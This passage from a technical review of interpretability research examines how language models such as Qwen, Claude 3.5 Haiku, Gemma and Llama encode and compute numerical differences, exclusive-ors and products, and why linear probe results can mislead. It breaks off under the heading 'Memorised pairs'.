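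A likely reason for this extra work is that subtraction alone produces signals of very different strengths. If the encoding were exactly logarithmic, the difference between 90 and 10 would be ln 9 ≈ 2.20, while the difference between 51 and 49 would be only 0.04. The model has to name the larger number in both cases, but a linear readout would give a signal 55 times stronger for the first pair than for the second. A nonlinear step can turn both differences into an equally clear "first" or "second". The patching experiments do not test close pairs like 51 and 49, because they only used numbers that differed by more than 10.

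Another measurement supports the idea that the MLP mixes the operands. Just before the layer 14 MLP, a alone explains 87 per cent of the variance in the coordinate along v₁, but by the end of the layer it explains only 35 per cent. The rest must depend on something else, most plausibly b.

So Qwen compares the two numbers, but there is no evidence that it computes their numerical difference. Before the MLP, a probe could recover a − b only by calculating it from the two coordinates. After the MLP, the direction that controls the answer encodes which number is larger, but not by how much. An accurate probe for a − b at either point would be compatible with this account.

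The same method extends to three numbers. At the third number, the activation contains three encodings along three directions, and the MLPs compute whether that number is the largest so far. Qwen has already compared the first two numbers at the position of the second. An attention head in layer 20 then combines these yes-or-no results at the last token. The evidence is weaker than for two numbers because the patches rarely changed the model's answer, so Hindupur and colleagues measured shifts in the scores of the possible answers instead.

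They claim that these directions are sufficient to control the comparison, not that the model needs them. Language models can often reach the same answer in several ways, so Qwen might still compare numbers correctly without these directions.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To predict where a line ends in text wrapped at a fixed width, a model has to know how many characters are left, which is the difference between the line width and the number of characters already used. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

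In one example, lines can hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop. Haiku has to work out that 50 − 42 = 8 and that 8 is less than 10, so the word belongs on a new line. The task involves two differences, and Haiku treats them in different ways.

The operands of the subtraction 50 − 42 are the line width and the character count. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, because the curve advances in one general direction. The probe's typical error is about 5 characters (if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150), enough to put many line breaks in the wrong place.

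The curve affects when the model breaks lines. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace that contains it, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for one count with that for another in this subspace alone, they changed whether the model broke the line.

### How attention detects a gap

The character count is available at the current token, and the line width at the earlier line breaks. An attention head combines them when it computes how strongly to attend to an earlier position. It turns the current activation into a query vector and the earlier one into a key vector, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. Each term in the resulting score multiplies a value that depends on the count by one that depends on the width, which a linear probe cannot do.

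A single circle shows why this is useful. Suppose the model stores the count i and the width w at the angles 2πi/T and 2πw/T, and the head's weights rotate the count forward by ε steps. The score is then

score = cos(2π(w − i − ε)/T)

The score depends only on the difference w − i between the line width and the character count, and is highest when exactly ε characters remain. For example, suppose the circle has 200 steps and the head has ε = 4. With a width of 50 and a count of 42, the difference is 8 and the score is cos 7.2° ≈ 0.99. With a count of 20, the difference is 30 and the score falls to cos 46.8° ≈ 0.68. The same head works for every line width, because a width of 80 and a count of 72 also differ by 8 and give the same score as 50 and 42.

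If the count i and the width w were each encoded along a line, the score would be a product such as i × w, perhaps with constants added to each factor. For a fixed width, the score could only rise or fall steadily as the count grows, so it could not peak at a chosen gap between the two.

Haiku's curves are more complicated than a circle, but its heads work in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues passed the encodings of count and width through the weights of one head and found that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not show this alignment. The first head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full. It then adds more of what it reads there to the current token's residual stream, which gives that stream information about the remaining space.

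One head would not be precise enough, because its output is nearly the same for some different counts, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku has several such heads with different values of ε. The output of one varies most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, another between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Each head's outputs lie almost on a line, but the sum of the heads' outputs follows a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it.

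This is good evidence that the model has formed a difference, because a response that peaks at a particular gap cannot come from adding separate functions of the two operands. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the encoded number of remaining characters by swapping in the average activation for a different number, which raised or lowered the probability of a line break as expected.

Their first attempts with patching and probing made little progress. They write in a footnote that, in hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities only after breaking the activations into sparse features and seeing which features influenced the prediction.

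### The second difference stays separate

To finish the task, Haiku must compare the 8 remaining characters with the 10 that the next word needs. About 90 per cent of the way through the network, it represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number and added the averages in pairs. A plane separated the combinations where the word fits from those where it does not.

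On activations from real text, this plane correctly ranks a random token followed by a line break against a random token followed by something else 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word.

This layout closely resembles the plane in Qwen. Both models place two quantities side by side so that a weighted sum can show which is larger, and a probe could succeed in either model before the model itself had compared them. Haiku also has sparse features that activate only when the next word is too long for the line, and others that activate only when it just fits. The second kind responds to a narrow range of differences, so the model must apply a nonlinear step to the two quantities at some point, as the MLPs do in Qwen.

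### Why one comparison uses lines and the other curves

The two studies' findings are compatible, although their titles suggest a disagreement. The findings differ mainly because the tasks require different information about the operands. Qwen can name the larger of two numbers using only the sign of their difference, which two line encodings supply. To count the remaining space, Haiku also needs the size of the difference, since an error of a few characters can lead to the wrong answer.

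Placing 150 counts along a straight line, with neighbours far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, would require very large activations for the high counts. Normalisation makes this harder because it removes most of the differences in length between activation vectors. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors longer. Haiku's final comparison involves much smaller numbers, mostly below 15, and its encodings there are less curved.

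The two models also compare quantities at different points in the network. In Qwen, the attention head moves a to the position of b regardless of a's value, and the MLPs then compare the two. In Haiku, the attention score itself compares the count with the width. This requires encodings that the head can rotate, so they must have at least two dimensions.

The methods also account for part of the contrast. Hindupur and colleagues searched for single directions that could change the answer and found them. They tested only whether a line is enough, so Qwen may use the curve as well. They limit their conclusion to quantities with a natural order and no cycle, and acknowledge that addition or questions about weekdays may depend on more of the geometry.

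### Durations between calendar dates

The number of days between two dates is a difference between positions on a cycle. March 15 is day 74 of a non-leap year and June 22 is day 173, so they are 99 days apart. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models to work out such durations. Their main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model that answered 42 per cent of the questions correctly.

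A linear probe fitted early in the network for the sine and cosine of the day of the year reached an R² of 0.98. But removing the probe's directions from the activations reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, about as much as removing random directions. A search at the same layer found a four-dimensional subspace that the model does depend on, and removing it reduced accuracy from 42 per cent to zero.

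Fadnavis and colleagues call this search DAS, but their version looks for the directions whose removal most harms the model's answer, rather than patching in values from other prompts. A subspace found this way is important for the answer, but it need not encode a duration or any other single quantity.

Several of the paper's results make it unlikely that the subspace encodes a duration. The subspace lies in layer 1 of a 26-layer network, but the paper places the conversion from dates to durations in layers 20 to 25. The words closest to the subspace's directions are the names of months. The sparse features closest to it respond to forms of the verb "to be", which occur in the questions. With the subspace removed, none of the model's answers even began with an integer, so the removal may have stopped the model from identifying what kind of answer the question requires.

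It did not stop the model from producing numbers in general, since accuracy on simple sums and on counting stayed at 100 per cent. On questions of the form "after removing b from a", accuracy fell from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent. Fadnavis and colleagues take this as a sign that subtraction and durations share a representation of numerical change, but the drop is a net loss of only eight correct answers out of 80.

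### The angle between probe and computation

Fadnavis and colleagues measure the angle between the probe's subspace (the readout) and the subspace whose removal destroys performance (the mediator), which they call the readout–mediator angle. At 0 degrees the two subspaces coincide, and at 90 degrees they are orthogonal.

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular. For two random subspaces of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle averages k/d. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so for k = 2 the typical angle is

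arccos √(2/2304) ≈ 88.3°

The measured angle was also 88.3 degrees. With four dimensions, it was 87.9 degrees, compared with 87.6 expected by chance. By this measure, the probe is no closer to the mediator than a random subspace is.

But the angle is a poor guide to what the model uses. The four leading principal components of the activations make an angle of 86.7 degrees with the mediator, within one degree of the angle expected by chance, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle limits the effect of a removal, but only if the activations vary equally in all directions. That condition fails in Gemma, where about 12 directions hold most of the variance. Removing the mediator also took away 19 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 3 per cent for the probe and 4 per cent for random directions. A random control that removed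 as much length as the mediator would have been a fairer comparison.

Subspaces that control the answer can overlap with readable directions well above chance. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used DAS to find 22-dimensional subspaces for arithmetic. Late in the network, the subspace for written addition overlapped with the directions that produce the answer's digits about 42 times as much as a random subspace would. The comparison used the model's own output directions, though, rather than the weights of a probe.

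### What the inert probe says about dates

The simplest explanation for why the removal did no harm is that the model can get the dates from somewhere else. Fadnavis and colleagues say the removal acts at the "pre-token position", apparently the last position before the answer. If so, the dates were still intact at their own tokens, and later attention heads could retrieve them from there.

The probe may also have relied on something that has little to do with calendar time. The same kind of probe reached an R² of 0.956 on an untrained Pythia 1.4B. An untrained network has no information about the order of the months, so the probe must have computed the day of the year from the identities of the words and numbers in the date.

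Gemma may still have a usable encoding of dates, even though the probe failed to change its answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) discusses a similar failure with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found a direction that changes that model's answer, so if a birth-year probe fails to change it, the probe is at fault. No such direction is known in advance for Gemma's dates, so either the probe is at fault or Gemma has no usable encoding to find.

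The most directly relevant results on differences come from Gemma's attention heads. Using a technique from the line-breaking study, Fadnavis and colleagues calculated each head's attention score between every pair of days in the year, then averaged the scores for pairs the same number of days apart. In 24 of the 208 heads, the average peaked strongly at certain gaps, mostly 30 or 61 days (about one or two months). None of the peaks was at 7 days. The researchers propose that the model builds longer durations from steps of these sizes.

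Heads tuned to a gap of 30 days would compute an interaction between the two dates, as Haiku's heads do for character counts. Removing the ten strongest of these heads together reduced accuracy by 17.2 points, though removing any single one had no effect. But a separate estimate of each head's contribution to the answer ranked the heads in an almost unrelated order (a rank correlation of 0.035). The heads may therefore be tuned to monthly gaps even if Gemma doesn't use that tuning to calculate durations.

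Probing for the duration would have helped to settle this. Fadnavis and colleagues list seven probe targets, including the day of the year, the month, the season and the day of the week, but not the duration. However, a probe for the number of days could do the subtraction itself, taking 74 from 173, if the model also stores the dates along lines. A better target would be whether the two dates are about 30 days apart. A probe could predict very little of that from separate encodings of the dates, but heads tuned to a gap of 30 days should make it readable.

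## Do language models form products?

The simplest product to test is that of two yes/no features, each written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The product is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ, so it encodes exclusive-or. A linear probe that receives the features separately can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If all four are equally common, accuracy above 75 per cent shows that some part of the model has combined the two features.

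### Exclusive-ors without an obvious use

Marks (2024) ran this test on Llama-2-13B in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The data were 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. Half of the statements, along with their negations, began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Each statement therefore had three yes/no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks fitted linear probes to the layer 14 activations at the closing full stop, training on 80 per cent of the statements and testing on the rest.

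The probes recovered the exclusive-ors with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious use in predicting text. The result was the same when the name came at the end, and when the prompts were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

In a further experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. No linear probe can detect "not" after this step, but probes still recovered the exclusive-or of "not" with each of the other two features, so the exclusive-or must have its own direction.

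Marks acknowledges in the comments that the training and test sets were not independent, because a statement could land in the training set and its negation in the test set. This flaw cannot explain the high accuracy. A statement and its negation begin with the same name, but only one contains "not", so the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" differs between them. A probe that merely recognised the city would therefore get the negation wrong.

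The effect may not hold for every model or every pair of features. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, pairing "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes scored above 90 per cent on the separate features but at most 75 per cent on their exclusive-or, which a probe can reach even if the model does not compute the exclusive-or. The commenter had low confidence in this result.

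### Why probes still work on new data

If models form exclusive-ors of arbitrary features, linear probes should often fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a feature a on prompts where another feature b always equals +1. On these prompts ab equals a, so the direction for the product predicts a as well as the direction for a itself. A probe that uses both equally computes

a + ab = a(1 + b)

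which is 2a on the training data but 0 wherever b is −1. On prompts of that kind the probe would be guessing.

In practice, probes often transfer better than this. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements. Probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whose claim about exclusive-ors had prompted the experiments, suggested that the activations vary less along the exclusive-or directions than along those of the basic features. A short calculation shows why this would help. Let the signal for ab be κ times as strong as the signal for a, along a perpendicular direction. A probe that fits the training data with the smallest possible weights then computes, up to a constant factor,

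a + κ²ab = a(1 + κ²b)

With κ = ½, the score is 1.25a on the training data and 0.75a on the new data. The probe still classifies every case correctly, but with less room for noise. Marks's plots are consistent with this suggestion. "Not" and "Alice" appear along the first and third principal components of the activations, but their exclusive-or appears only from about the sixth component onward.

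### Useful computation or by-product?

It remains unclear why Llama would form these products. Shah argued that they may be useful. A weighted sum of a constant, a, b and ab can express any function of two yes/no features, because there are four weights to choose and four combinations to match. For example, ¼(1 + a + b + ab) equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If a model stores ab, later layers can read any such function without another nonlinear step. Combining other features with "not" could also help a model work out what a negated statement means.

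This is less convincing for "true" and "banana". Another commenter proposed that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they lack information about which ones later layers will use. If so, training a model to be compact should remove the unused combinations.

The exclusive-ors could instead be a by-product of other computation, since every nonlinear layer mixes its inputs to some extent. To test whether random mixing is enough, Marks shuffled the weights within each of Llama's parameter matrices. Probes on the shuffled model still detected "Alice" and "not", but reached at most 75 per cent accuracy on the exclusive-or. One commenter objected that the exclusive-ors could still be a by-product of training, because training, unlike shuffling, tends to produce representations from which many quantities are linearly readable.

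A commenter passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU MLPs with skip connections, which add each MLP's input to its output as in a transformer. Probes found the exclusive-ors of pairs of entries when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when all its entries were independent.

The difference comes from how much of each unit's input the two features supply. Suppose a ReLU unit receives w₁a + w₂b plus contributions from everything else, and that those contributions follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaged over them, the unit's output contains approximately

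½w₁a + ½w₂b + 0.4(w₁w₂/σ)ab

The term for the product is therefore about 0.8w₂/σ times as large as the term for a. This ratio is about 2.5 per cent if b is one of 1,000 independent entries with similar weights, and about 25 per cent if the vector repeats only ten entries. Random mixing therefore produces clear exclusive-ors only for features that make up a large share of the activations. The commenter noted that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not enough for this.

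A closely related proposal is that a model writes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. An attention head that carries both features has less attention left for a when it also attends to b, and an MLP unit that responds to both may already be near its limit. If a contributes the vector v + e when b is +1 and v − e when b is −1, its contribution is

a(v + be) = av + ab·e

so any consistent difference e is itself a direction for the exclusive-or. It can be small, because a probe with thousands of weights can amplify it. The proposal also predicts that exclusive-ors will be weak compared with the features themselves, which is what Marks's plots show. But Shah's account predicts the same, since a model would devote fewer resources to a less useful quantity.

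Marks favoured a different by-product explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with "a and b", and a probe could add up these weak signals. For features written as 0 and 1, the exclusive-or is a + b − 2(a and b), so a probe that can recover "a and b" can also recover the exclusive-or. Marks still found it surprising that the weak signals would add up to near-perfect accuracy.

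### A toy network that computes "and"

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a network in which an exclusive-or appears as a by-product. The network takes 100 yes/no inputs, exactly three of which are on at a time, and must output whether both inputs are on for each of the 4,950 pairs. It has 1,000 ReLU units and a linear output layer, so there are too few units for each pair to have its own.

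In the trained network, every unit receives every input with one of only two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. The choice of weight for each input looks random. For any pair of inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of the two weights. The table shows each group's output when the other inputs are off and the unit has a constant input of 0.05.

| v₁ | v₂ | A: both weights positive | B1: only v₁ positive | B2: only v₂ positive | C: both negative |
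|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum 4(A + C − B1 − B2) equals 1 only in the last row, so it computes "and". The same four columns also yield the exclusive-or, as (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C, although the training did not require it.

A probe needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall to read the exclusive-or as to read v₁ alone. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so Newgas expects probes to rely on v₁ when both features fit the training data. That would explain how probes can still generalise even when exclusive-ors are readable.

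When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output layer, the pattern of output weights was similar. Random mixing is enough here because only three inputs are on at once, so each supplies a large share of what a unit receives. It was not enough in the shuffled Llama. The toy network therefore shows that exclusive-ors can arise as a by-product, but not that those in the real Llama did.

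### Probes that multiply for the model

Subject–verb agreement is a natural exclusive-or in language, since a subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used it to compare probes on three small Pythia models. They applied 30 linear probes for properties of individual words to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores. A second probe was then used to predict from these scores whether the two words agreed. This second probe was either linear, fully quadratic, or a restricted quadratic that adds linear terms to a single product of two weighted sums.

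The table gives their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The subject and the verb always came from different sentences, so the model could not compare them, and the probe did all the multiplication. The experiment shows that the restricted quadratic probe is a good tool for finding products, but not whether language models form them. It also could not have detected a separate exclusive-or direction like the ones in Llama, because the second probe received only the scores for individual words.

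The linear probe scores well above 0.5, although it would score exactly 0.5 on an exclusive-or of two balanced features. This is probably because singular words are more common than plural ones. If 63 per cent of both subjects and verbs were singular, most agreeing pairs would be singular, and a linear score that favoured singular words would reach about 0.74.

The full quadratic probe did worse than the restricted one because it overfitted. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data, even though it had only 60 inputs instead of thousands of activations. Lee and Kondor also applied the method to a possible safety monitor that flags a response if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The flag is the exclusive-or of whether the request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. The restricted quadratic probe reached 0.976, and the linear one 0.906.

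### Products that a task requires

Networks do form exclusive-ors when the task depends on them. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on Rule 150, in which each cell in a row takes as its new value the exclusive-or of its old value and its two neighbours' old values. The study applied the output layer to earlier activations to see when the answer appears. In two separately trained networks, accuracy was 0 per cent after the first layer and 100 per cent after the second. The second layer's MLP contains units that respond to parity, one of which had an average activation of 1.00 when the exclusive-or was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

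The board game Othello provides a less artificial case. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained on sequences of Othello moves, and probes used to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with one hidden layer had much lower error rates. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong in 25 to 26 per cent of cases at every layer, hardly better than linear ones, so their success on the trained model depended on something it had learned.

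Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes can recover the board from the model if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Before this result, the model seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites the result as early evidence for the hypothesis.

The two sets of labels differ by a product. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when ct = +1. If the model stores ct, it has already done the multiplication, and a linear probe can read the result. To recover the colour, the probe would have to multiply by t again, since c = (ct)t. The stored value equals c on black's turns and −c on white's, so no single weight works over a whole game. A probe fitted only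 to black's turns, or only to white's, should recover the colour, though the two would need weights of opposite sign. A probe for all turns fails only partially, because it can still separate empty squares from occupied ones.

This product has a clear use, unlike the exclusive-or of "true" and "banana". A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A model that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can apply this rule unchanged on every turn, whereas one that represents them as black and white would need a separate version for each player.

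The model can work out whether a disc is "mine" without first working out its colour. If no discs are flipped and no turns are skipped, the disc placed at move k belongs to the player of move n whenever n − k is even. The sign for "mine" is then cos(π(n − k)), which is the product of the parity signs of the two move numbers (+1 for even, −1 for odd). An attention head could provide this sign by attending from move n only to earlier moves of the same parity.

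### How a transformer multiplies modulo a prime

Multiplication modulo a prime is easier to study than ordinary multiplication, because discrete logarithms turn it into addition around a circle. Modulo 13, for example, the powers of 2 give these exponents:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

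For 6 × 9, the exponents 5 and 8 add up to 13, which wraps round to 1, the exponent of 2. On a circle of twelve steps, 6 sits at 150 degrees and 9 at 240 degrees. The cosine of the summed angle is

(−0.87)(−0.5) − (0.5)(−0.87) = 0.87

which is the cosine of 30 degrees, where 2 sits. The network can therefore use the same trigonometric identities as for addition.

Nguyen found signs of this method in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. The network had the same architecture and training settings as the clock network for addition, and it was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,544 pairs. Its loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly to near zero between about 9,000 and 14,000 passes through the training data, and it ended with 100 per cent accuracy.

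Earlier studies had concluded that such networks use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. Nguyen showed that this result depends on how the numbers are ordered. When the numbers are in their usual order, the variation in their embeddings is spread evenly over all frequencies. When they are ordered by exponent, most of the variation falls on four circles, on which each step in the exponent covers 2/112, 8/112, 47/112 or 56/112 of a full turn. Ordered this way, 496 of the 512 MLP units also respond mainly to a single frequency, whereas none do in the usual order.

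The fourth circle is another case of exclusive-or. Since 56 is half of 112, each step is half a turn, so the circle has only two points, one for even exponents and one for odd ones. A number with an even exponent is a square modulo 113, and a product is a square exactly when both factors are squares or neither is. The network therefore has to multiply two signs on this circle, just as Llama would for "Alice" and "not".

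A probe for the plain number would recover almost nothing from these embeddings. The exponents of a and 113 − a differ by 56, so the two numbers sit at the same point on the circles for 2, 8 and 56, and these circles carry no linear information about whether a number is large or small. The 28 possible circles that separate a from 113 − a together account for all the variance in the number, an average of about 4 per cent each, but the network relies on only one of them, the circle for 47. A probe for the cosine and sine of the exponent on each circle should work much better, but a researcher would have to know to look for them.

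The outputs of many units form diagonal stripes when plotted against the two exponents, so they vary with the sum of the exponents. This is good evidence that the network forms the product. However, Nguyen did not intervene on the circles, and the step-by-step account of the calculation is a derivation that approximates what the network does. The mechanism appeared for all ten primes tested, from 59 to 113. For 113, it appeared in about 80 per cent of training runs with different random seeds.

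Taking discrete logarithms turns a power into a product, since the discrete logarithm of bʸ is y times that of b. Nguyen reports that a two-layer transformer learned to compute aᵇ modulo 41 perfectly, but does not yet know how it does so. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on a nested power, b raised to the power aˣ, modulo 59. The models had to infer a and b from examples in the prompt.

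When models were trained on prompts that first gave examples of aˣ and bˣ separately, a linear classifier could later read the intermediate value aˣ (modulo 58) with high accuracy. This value was most readable around layers 5 and 6, before the final answer. The classifier did much worse on models trained without such prompts, although these models also learned to solve most of the problems. So a model can reach the right answer without a linearly readable version of the intermediate step a person would expect.

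### Ordinary products in pretrained models

Discrete logarithms apply to modular multiplication, so they don't help compute an ordinary product such as 47 × 68. A model could instead add the ordinary logarithms of the two numbers. Zhu and colleagues' probes recovered log₂ of the operands, but their results do not show that the models multiply this way.

Over a narrow range, a logarithmic encoding is hard to distinguish from a linear one. For the integers from 10 to 99, a straight line explains about 93 per cent of the variance in the logarithm. A probe for log(ab) could therefore reach an R² of about 0.93 on two-digit numbers even if the model stores the two numbers separately and linearly, and computes neither logarithms nor products.

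Quotients raise the same difficulty. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer on a task whose answer is digit D of a number N in base B. One way to find it is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. For the tens digit of 375, this gives 37.5, then 37, then 7. Linear probes recovered the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. But probes could also recover much of the intermediate quantities from the untrained network, so a high score does not show that the network had learned to divide.

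Multi-digit multiplication, as taught in schools, multiplies pairs of digits and adds the results in columns. For 47 × 68, the partial products are 7 × 8, 4 × 8, 7 × 6 and 4 × 6. As with products of whole numbers, a probe for one of these can score well even if the model hasn't multiplied anything. If both digits are uniform from 0 to 9 and the model encodes them separately, the probe can reach an R² of up to 0.83. The same limit applies to the sum of the partial products in one column (before carries), because each product in a column uses a different pair of digits. A probe's R² must therefore exceed 0.83 to be evidence that the model has multiplied.

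The last digit of the product offers a much stricter test. A researcher could place it on a circle of ten steps and fit a linear probe for the sine, sin(2πab/10). For any fixed a, replacing b with 10 − b reverses the sign of this sine. For example, 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 2 = 14, and the digits 6 and 4 have sines of −0.59 and 0.59. The sine therefore averages to zero over b, and by symmetry over a, so separate encodings of the operands give an R² of exactly 0. (The cosine is less useful, with a limit of 0.31, because the last digit is always 0 when either operand ends in 0.)

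None of these experiments shows a pretrained language model forming the ordinary product ab. The units in Llama's layer 18 multiply readings of two operands, but only to build a sum. One could test for the product as Feucht and colleagues tested for the sum, by fitting a probe for the sine of the product's last digit at the last token of prompts such as "7*8=".

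## When does a probe's success or failure mislead?

If a linear probe can recover the sine of a product's last digit, some nonlinear step must have mixed the operands. But the mixing may result from the network's random starting weights, and the rest of the model may not use the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence. A failure can also mislead, since the quantity may be encoded in a different place or form from the one the probe tested.

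### Random features make smooth targets readable

In a layer of ReLU units with random weights, each unit receives both operands and has a different threshold, so its output is an arbitrary function of a and b that includes some interaction between them. One such unit helps little in predicting cos(α + β), but with thousands of them, training can find probe weights that make the useful parts add up and the rest cancel.

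If two quantities are encoded as angles α and β on two circles, and the units of a random layer receive cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β with normally distributed weights, a short calculation shows how strongly the outputs reflect the sum and difference. About 7 per cent of the variance in the outputs follows the cosine and sine of α + β, and another 7 per cent follows those of α − β. A probe can amplify signals of this strength, so a wide random layer makes both the sum and the difference readable. In a real model, other information at the same position dilutes the signal, which may be why the exclusive-ors disappeared when Marks shuffled Llama's weights.

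Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version of the argument. Suppose that the target equals a weighted average of all the features that the random draw could have produced, which is true of most smooth functions. A probe on d random features then works like an opinion poll. It replaces the average over the whole population with an average over a sample, and its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The probe succeeds if

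d ≥ kK²M² / (εδ)

where k is the number of targets, K the largest size of a feature, and M a measure of how complicated the targets are. The researcher chooses the acceptable error ε and the acceptable chance δ of an unlucky draw. For one target with K = 1, M = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 800 random features are enough. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each position. Targets that change rapidly have a larger M and need more features.

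### Two networks with the same probe score

Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. They left one version of the network with its random weights and trained another to output the two numbers through a linear readout. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 1.000 from either version. On the random network, the probe came close to this score with only about 100 units.

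The trained network's activations lie almost exactly on a plane with the two numbers as its axes, whereas the random network's activations lie on a curved surface and the probe uses only a small part of their variation. The paper proposes three diagnostics to distinguish such cases.

The first is the reverse R², which measures how well the quantities predict the activations instead of the other way round. If the activations consist of two quantities and 98 unrelated values, all with equal variance, the ordinary, or forward, R² is 1 but the reverse R² is 0.02. In the simulation, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the trained network's reverse R² fell to 0.78, although its forward R² was still 1.000.

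The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, checks whether the leading principal components of the activations are linear functions of the quantities. The first two components explained 99.6 per cent of the variance in the trained network and 25 per cent in the random one. But the diagnostic rescales the components to equal variance, and the random network still scored 0.71 on it at the largest width.

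The third diagnostic is transfer to new conditions. The researchers fitted probes near the centre of the square of possible inputs and tested them further out. At the largest width, probes scored 1.00 on the trained network and 0.89 on the random one, so this diagnostic also becomes worse at distinguishing the two as networks grow wider.

The real models in the study were all vision models. For the main one, DINOv3-B/16, probes recovered the positions of objects in drawn scenes with a forward R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was 0.18. An untrained copy had a reverse R² of 0.02, so training had added structure related to the positions, though most of the variation in the activations concerned other things. Nobody has yet shown how high the reverse R² is for language models.

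A baseline can also come out too low if the probe isn't tuned. The untrained copy's forward R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, but rose to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the penalty. Tuning the probe only for the trained model will therefore exaggerate what training added.

A low reverse R² can also mislead, because the first two diagnostics assume flat encodings. Suppose a model stores only a digit, placed exactly on a period-10 circle. Predicting the circle's two coordinates from the digit as a plain number gives a reverse R² of only 0.32, while predicting them from the digit's cosine and sine gives 1. Even with the right inputs, a sum that occupies a few of Llama's 4,096 dimensions will score low however much the model relies on it, so the comparison with an untrained network matters more than the score itself.

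*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's example, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from a language model with random weights. Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can reset a single block or use a partly trained version of the model as a baseline to find out where a readable quantity comes from.

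### Memorised pairs

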